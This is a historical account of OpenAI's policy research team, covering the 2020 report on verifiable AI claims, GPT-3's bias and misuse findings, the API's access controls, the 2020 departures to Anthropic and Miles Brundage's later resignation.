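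The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and had 59 authors from universities, companies and think tanks. Brundage and his OpenAI colleague Gretchen Krueger were among the five lead authors, and Clark, Askell and O'Keefe contributed. The report called for developers to make claims precise enough for evidence to count against them. For example, a developer could promise to follow a published set of rules on data instead of saying "We will act in society's interests", which is too broad to test. The report proposed ten mechanisms for producing the evidence, grouped under institutions, software and hardware.

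Third-party audits were the most ambitious of the institutional proposals. An auditor would see things that a company has good reason not to publish, such as trade secrets, personal data or a model open to misuse, and report whether the company's claims about them were accurate. The auditor might be a public body with the power to punish, or a private firm. Nobody had yet worked out how to audit an AI system or who should pay, so the paper recommended only that a task force study the question.

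Some laboratories already had their own red teams. Brundage and colleagues suggested that specialists from several organisations form a professional community, so that small companies could draw on their skills and developers would learn from weaknesses found in each other's systems. But they thought trade secrets would get in the way, especially in fields as competitive as self-driving cars, and that red teams that all used the same methods could create a false sense of security.

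Bias and safety bounties would pay outsiders for reporting flaws, as software companies already do for security bugs. The report also recommended that developers share their AI incidents, meaning cases in which a system caused harm or could have. This is a collective action problem, since a company that reports a failure is embarrassed by it while everyone else learns from it. The report therefore proposed that a neutral organisation collect incident reports in confidence and remove the names.

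The software mechanisms apply to particular AI systems. An audit trail logs how developers designed, trained and ran a system, and investigators could use it like an aircraft's flight recorder. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its answers, but a convincing wrong explanation would lead people to trust the system more than they should. Privacy techniques can back up a promise about personal data. For example, a company can train a model across many users' phones without collecting the raw data, and add statistical noise so that nobody can extract one person's records from the model.

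Hardware can also support claims. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, protects data and models even from an intruder who has broken into the rest of the machine, but in 2020 only general-purpose chips had them, not chips specialised for AI. If companies accounted precisely for their computing power, an auditor could notice when one had more than its declared projects used, and ask about the rest. Finally, the report asked governments to pay for much more computing for academics, so that researchers with no financial stake could rebuild large models, or run enough tests on them to check companies' claims.

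Suppose a company says of a new language model, "We have looked for the main biases." This claim can hardly be tested, because the company decides which biases are the main ones. To make it more testable, the company could publish the groups and prompts it tested, with the results, and offer a bounty for any serious bias missing from the list. Somebody then reports that the model gives worse medical information when the question is in a regional dialect. The company pays the bounty and adds the finding to the model's documentation even if it has no fix, as the report recommended in some cases. The claim now looks weaker. If nobody had reported anything, that would have been only mild support for the claim, since few people may have tried.

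An auditor with access to the company's records can go further by checking that the tests took place before release, repeating some of them, and reading the bounty submissions the company rejected. She might conclude that the company ran the tests it described but had no good reason for leaving out dialects, though she still could not certify that the model was unbiased.

Narrower claims are generally easier to check, but the public mostly cares about broad ones. Brundage and colleagues gave two more reasons why verifiable claims would not be enough. Nobody may bother to verify them, and people harmed by a system may lack the power to act when a claim proves false. They concluded that regulation would be necessary. None of their ten recommendations committed OpenAI to anything by a particular date.

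### What the team found in GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the following month. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could attempt a new task, such as translating text or correcting grammar, given a few examples in its prompt and no further training.

Cameron, the senior OpenAI member who had described the GPT-2 decision to the Oxford researcher, said the company delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months because of worries about AGI. It then chose to release "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, without a blog post like the one that had announced GPT-2.

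The GPT-3 paper lists the policy team's individual contributions. Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts and advised the others. Sandhini Agarwal studied fairness and representation, Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed the threat of malicious use, and Askell and Girish Sastry ran the tests with human readers. Krueger edited and red-teamed the policy sections.

In the readers' test, people judged whether a person or a machine had written short news articles. They were right about 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and about 52% of the time for the largest GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for GPT-3 was also about 52% on articles of around 500 words. Herbert-Voss's analysis was more reassuring. Specialists who track sophisticated attackers had seen no discernible change in the attackers' operations since GPT-2, and language models did not yet seem worth a large investment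 to such groups. But this evidence concerned past behaviour with weaker models, and the readers' test suggested that GPT-3 was considerably more useful for deception.

The bias tests found many of the same biases the team had seen in GPT-2. Of 388 occupations, 83% were more likely to be followed by a word for a man than by one for a woman. Text about Black people had the most negative tone in five of the seven model sizes. Words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* presents these results as a first look at the problem and states that the model keeps the biases of its training data.

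It was less clear how to address GPT-3's biases. OpenAI and Stanford researchers met with outside specialists that autumn to discuss the model, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which Brundage and Clark co-wrote, summarises the meeting. One participant thought that every dataset is biased in some way, so developers have to decide which biases are harmful and by what standard. Another pointed out that people usually analyse bias in a particular use, which is hard for a system with so many uses. Proposals included filtering the model's output with a second model and running a larger set of bias tests before release.

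GPT-3 also illustrated why the verifiable claims report had recommended computing power for academic researchers. A bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. Its researchers instead compared the scores on each benchmark with and without the suspect questions, and marked two results as doubtful. They disclosed the error, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have afforded to repeat the training and check the results.

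### Control through an API

The API began inside OpenAI around January 2020, when, Cameron said, some researchers wanted an easy way for colleagues to try the large models, because more users meant more discoveries. People soon realised that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money was good for that relationship. OpenAI opened a trial version to customers in June 2020, with GPT-3 as the first model. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 quietly, but in July early users' demonstrations spread across the internet, and it became one of the most discussed AI systems up to that time.

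Robin, the other OpenAI staff member, nevertheless saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". With GPT-2, OpenAI could decide only which version to publish and when, and could not take one back. Users of the API never received the weights, so the company could give them access to its largest model right away and change the rules later. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on the API. OpenAI staff sometimes red-teamed these products using test accounts, and classifiers scanned the text for uses such as political propaganda. Through this monitoring, OpenAI found in 2021 that players of AI Dungeon were generating sexual stories about children, and it had the game's makers add a filter.

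In summer 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, borrowed a doctoral student's access to GPT-3 and spent about two weeks publishing its self-help articles as ordinary blog posts. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not step in, and it is hard to see how it could have known, because the text was harmless and the deception lay in where Porr posted it.

The method also depended on GPT-3 being hard to copy, and OpenAI did better at this than before. Connor Leahy, who had kept his GPT-2 copy private, now wanted an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers could study its inner workings. His group, EleutherAI, struggled to get enough chips, and in February 2022 its best model was still about a ninth of GPT-3's size. But the API protected only the model, and Leahy thought that nearly all the damage had come from the paper, which showed everyone that making models bigger worked.

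Outside researchers had more practical complaints. Many waited for access at first, and those who got it worked within monthly quotas. They could test what the model did but seldom why, because they could not inspect the weights, watch the model's internal activity, or compare versions from different stages of training. They also could not search the training data, and one language researcher complained that this left nobody sure whether an apparently new ability was really text copied from the internet. OpenAI gave free access to groups at more than 15 universities, and academics used it to publish studies of GPT-3's errors and its bias against Muslims.

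All this left one company deciding what people could do with the model. Cameron said that small companies should not make such decisions, but that OpenAI had to "in the absence of any decent regulatory regime or norms".

### Which proposals caught on by 2026

Several of the 2020 proposals have since been tried, usually in a smaller form. In 2021 Twitter held one bias bounty contest, with a top prize of $3,500, for finding flaws in the algorithm that had cropped users' photographs. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot programme of shared computing for AI researchers in January 2024. Companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, donated some of the resources, although the report had warned that industry donations would depend on how well the industry was doing.

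Red teaming spread furthest. OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This was close to the cooperation between rivals that Askell and colleagues had in mind, but the models were already public, so neither company had to delay a release.

Outside assessment took longer. It began with short tests before a release, such as those that METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, ran on GPT-4 in 2023 and Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI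 announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenAI's terms are looser than in 2019, when it could refuse, on safety grounds, to let its GPT-2 partners publish, and METR's staff at Anthropic can see much that an API user cannot. But both arrangements are voluntary, and the companies chose whom to admit. The 2020 report called for private auditors to complement government regulation, and for governments and civil society to hold those auditors to account.

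## The departure to Anthropic and policy research under Brundage, from December 2020

The policy team lost its director, Clark, about half a year after customers began using GPT-3 through the API. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Clark was one of these colleagues, but OpenAI did not name any of them or mention policy staff in the announcement.

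### Who left, and when

OpenAI's employees had learned of Amodei's departure at a meeting earlier that month. He thanked Altman and said they all shared the goal of safe AGI, so everyone in the field had to work together. Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship for years to come. OpenAI also put Mira Murati, who had helped lead the API's launch, in charge of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job.

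Clark announced his departure on Twitter, as did Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability research. Readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, noted both posts and named four other researchers who had left: Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. They also found departure dates on LinkedIn for Dario's sister Daniela Amodei (December), Nicholas Joseph (January) and Askell (February 2021). These dates may mark a last day on the payroll, so Askell did not necessarily decide to leave later than the others.

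Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. It made its public debut on 28 May, announcing $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dario Amodei was chief executive and Daniela Amodei president. The announcement (Anthropic, 2021) listed the team's earlier research, nearly all of it technical. The item closest to policy was the analysis of AI's growing use of computing power, which Clark had cited to Congress. The company said it was hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff.

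Counts of the OpenAI employees who left for Anthropic vary. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted the Amodeis and at least nine others. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) counted around 12 other OpenAI alumni. Only seven people have the title of co-founder. Clark is one of them, according to his former Bloomberg editor in Entrepreneur.

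The five best-known members of the policy team went different ways.

| Person | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Left in December 2020, co-founded Anthropic | His Twitter post, as forum readers reported it, and his later biographies |
| Askell | Left around February 2021, joined Anthropic | A LinkedIn date, reported second-hand |
| Solaiman | Still at OpenAI in June 2021, later at Hugging Face | Her published papers |
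| O'Keefe | Still at OpenAI in 2023 | His published papers |
| Brundage | Stayed until October 2024 | His own essay |

Most of the five therefore stayed, but the team lost its leadership. Within weeks, OpenAI lost both its policy director and Daniela Amodei, whose last post there, according to AI Business, was vice president of safety and policy.

### Products and Microsoft

In December 2020, OpenAI explained the departures by saying that the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". It attributed this description to the people leaving and mentioned no disagreement.

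When Anthropic launched, Waters and Kruppa (2021), in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment, and to tension between research and commercial interests. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei denied having left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation as such. He said that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was about how to do it.

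A memo from his last weeks at OpenAI supports him. Keach Hagey described it in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in March 2026. In the memo, Amodei distinguished "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good companies", which research the safety of AGI and address its dangers and opportunities. He put OpenAI in the first group. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, which left room for a business. In its launch statement, Anthropic likewise mentioned deploying systems, and said only that it would concentrate on research "in the immediate term".

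OpenAI's description was accurate about Anthropic's early plans but left out the dispute over how to run a commercial laboratory. Anthropic has faced the same problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei admitted to struggling to balance safety with profits.

### Safety and trust

Karen Hao, whose 2020 profile had accused OpenAI of secrecy, put much more weight on safety in her book *Empire of AI*. In the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), she writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. She argues that because Amodei took it very seriously, he saw Altman's conduct as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary corporate manoeuvring. She mentions Altman's lack of openness about the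 Microsoft deal and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, which they later discovered was misleading.

Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 even though he and the other founders feared AI. Hao describes his position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. He could therefore favour building larger models and still object to the people who would decide how to use them. The disagreement about safety was largely about whom to trust with those decisions.

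Amodei's explanations have moved in that direction. In 2023 he said he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, which Business Today (2026) quotes, he said he saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share. He said it was better for each side to go off and do its own thing.

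Hagey's report describes two episodes that would explain the distrust. In 2018, after Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

The second episode came a few months after November 2019. Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela Amodei brought in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

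Sutskever, who had stayed at OpenAI when the Amodeis left, made a similar complaint in 2023. He sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he confirmed this under oath on 1 October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and others. This makes the Amodeis' complaint more believable, since Sutskever had no stake in Anthropic's version of events. But he wrote the memo three years after the split, and he took much of it from Murati without checking it with the people involved. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

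Altman rejected such descriptions when he testified at the trial in May 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

### Power and credit

The quarrel was partly about control and credit, and by Hagey's account it started well before Microsoft's investment. In 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions, and 10% to 20% of the roughly 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei considered needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman had his idea of selling AGI to governments. Amodei thought selling it to rivals such as Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and considered quitting.

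The two men later fought over language models. Brockman wanted to work on the GPT project, and Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario gave Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman as one reason for keeping him out, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave in.

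Amodei also felt that Altman underplayed his role. He resented Brockman discussing the Charter on a podcast because he thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. This is one of the few clues to who wrote the Charter. When Altman made him vice president of research in 2019, an email to the board promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, he agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

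The arrangement soon broke down. In March 2020, Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she answered him point by point. Toward the end of the year, she led the exit negotiations. Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Dario said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

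Neither condition mentions safety research, products or Microsoft, which suggests that control was the deciding issue in the negotiations. Safety could still have been a real concern, because someone who distrusts a chief executive's judgment about a dangerous technology has good reason to want to answer to the board instead. Events in 2023 also suggest that control was important. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of both companies, according to Sutskever's testimony. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew attributes the original split to differences over how to run an AI start-up, given how fast the technology was advancing and its possible risks.

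Everyone involved has a reason to prefer a particular explanation of the departure. In December 2020 OpenAI was trying to win customers and had nothing to gain from describing a feud. Anthropic's reputation rests on being safer than its competitors, and Hagey reports that it thinks of itself internally as the "healthy alternative". That reputation has become valuable. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes it as one of the world's most valuable companies. Hagey spoke to current and former employees of both companies, so her account is harder to dismiss as one side's story, although most of her sources are anonymous.

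Clark's and Askell's reasons for leaving are much less clear. Hao attributes the disagreement about catastrophic risk to Anthropic's founders as a group, which includes Clark, but the episodes Hagey describes are almost all about the Amodeis. In *About*, the biography on his website, Clark mentions the change of employer but gives no reason for it. His later criticism of Brockman's plan for governments shows that he disliked some of OpenAI's early thinking, but he stayed for about three years after that plan.

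### Did the safety staff leave together?

In 2022, an OpenAI researcher disputed the common description of the split as OpenAI's safety staff walking out, in a post that Altman and Murati had reviewed in draft. The main group working on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) in late 2020 was the seven-member Reflection team. In 2022, four of the seven were still at OpenAI, and none worked at Anthropic.

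The count excluded interpretability, the area the split damaged most. After Olah left, most of that research at OpenAI stopped, and several members of his former team stayed but moved to other work. The alignment team also lost its best-known member, Paul Christiano, who announced his departure about a month after Amodei's. The company recruited Jan Leike to lead its alignment work.

Critics replied that the count was accurate but misleading. Many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked as engineers or in other jobs, so a list of the alignment team would miss them. One critic, who said he might be wrong, believed that this wider group had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders mostly about safety, and that Amodei took much of its talent with him. A former employee added that safety-minded colleagues had objected to several decisions that sped up AI, and that this was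 ultimately connected to many of the departures, though not directly to his own. The researcher then amended his post to say that the count alone gave an incomplete picture of the split.

Both sides can be right. The alignment team did not move to Anthropic, but concern about safety could still have been common among those who did. The seven included nobody from the policy team, so counting them doesn't show what happened there. The policy team's membership is better evidence. O'Keefe was an effective altruist who took the long-term risks of AI seriously, and Brundage had spent years studying them. Both were still at OpenAI in 2021, so not everyone who worried about those risks felt obliged to leave. Personal loyalty, job offers and different guesses about where one could do more good may each have mattered, but there is little evidence for choosing between them.

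### What Brundage took over

Brundage was Head of Policy Research by August 2022, when Krohn (2022) interviewed him for *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, but the date of his appointment is uncertain. The work at first continued across the split. His paper with Clark on the GPT-3 discussions with Stanford came out in February 2021, after Clark had left.

In June 2021 Solaiman and her OpenAI colleague Christy Dennison published a method for adapting a language model to a chosen set of values. They described how the model should respond on sensitive subjects such as violence, health and inequality, wrote 80 sample answers, and trained GPT-3 further on them. Human raters judged that the adapted models kept closer to the chosen values than the originals did, and that larger models improved more.

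The team's earlier research on GPT-2 and GPT-3 had mainly measured bias, but this method let two policy researchers change a model's output with few resources. It also made the question from the Stanford discussions harder to avoid, because somebody had to choose the values. Solaiman and Dennison chose a set for a demonstration and acknowledged that no single set would suit every society.

By 2022 OpenAI had roughly 15 policy researchers, compared with about 100 people working on making its models more capable and 30 on alignment, though some outsiders thought the alignment figure was too high. Policy research included a geopolitics group and a governance group, which advised OpenAI's leaders on avoiding existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Chahal, a researcher in the geopolitics group, said that policy research studied OpenAI's current and potential impact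 on the world and recommended policies for advanced AI to the company and to people outside it.

Brundage's staff were still closely involved in releases. Krohn credits Brundage with a part in the rollout of Codex, which writes software; DALL-E, which generates images; and CLIP, which classifies images. Brundage later wrote that his teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and driven its first several system cards, which are published with a model and describe its risks and how the company tested for them. His teams also published research on regulating the most advanced AI and on governing the computing power behind it. The red teaming and the system cards put some of the 2020 report on verifiable claims into practice, although OpenAI still decided whom to invite as red teamers and what to publish in the cards.

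Dealing with governments became a separate job. In 2020 O'Keefe had described research, internal advice and outside advocacy as the work of a single team, and Clark had gone to Congress himself. By 2026 OpenAI had a global affairs team under Chris Lehane, whom Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* calls the company's top lobbyist. New recruits included a former White House economic official who had run public policy for Amazon in New York, and a Republican policy veteran from Meta. Because Congress had failed to pass a national standard, Lehane tried to get large states to pass similar laws that would together work as one. Axios reported that OpenAI had influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York.

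In 2019 Clark had criticised companies for leaving this work to lobbyists. But OpenAI then had no products and no state laws to worry about, and a handful of researchers could hardly have followed bills in dozens of legislatures. The drawback of separating the jobs was that the people who studied a model's risks no longer necessarily explained them to lawmakers.

### AGI Readiness and Brundage's resignation

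In his last post, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board. He took readiness to mean both OpenAI's ability to manage increasingly powerful systems and the rest of the world's ability to do so, including by regulating OpenAI. When he announced his resignation in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he treated whether OpenAI and the world were on course to be ready in time as a separate question.

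He gave three reasons for leaving and said it was hard to rank them. He could no longer publish on all the subjects he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent that it reviewed its publications from many angles. He wanted to be less biased, and for other people to see him that way. He had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do, so he expected to achieve more from outside.

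In 2018, Brundage had raised the case for withholding some research to keep it from attackers, and he later helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing rules. He still thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but he felt that OpenAI's had "become too much". A company with a reputation to protect can have reasons other than safety for delaying a policy paper, but Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of using safety as an excuse to hide such reasons.

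Brundage remained supportive of OpenAI when he resigned, praising its recent additions to the board and telling most people considering a job there to take it. But OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team when he left. The team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The rest joined other teams, and some of their projects went to Josh Achiam, who was building the Mission Alignment group.

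Brundage said he would start or join a nonprofit, and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. Clark first ran policy at Anthropic and by 2026 was its Head of Public Benefit, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He still writes Import AI, which now has more than 100,000 readers. Askell took on more technical work at Anthropic, where she has led work on the character and values of its model, Claude. Solaiman went on to lead policy at Hugging Face, whose business depends on people being able to download models.
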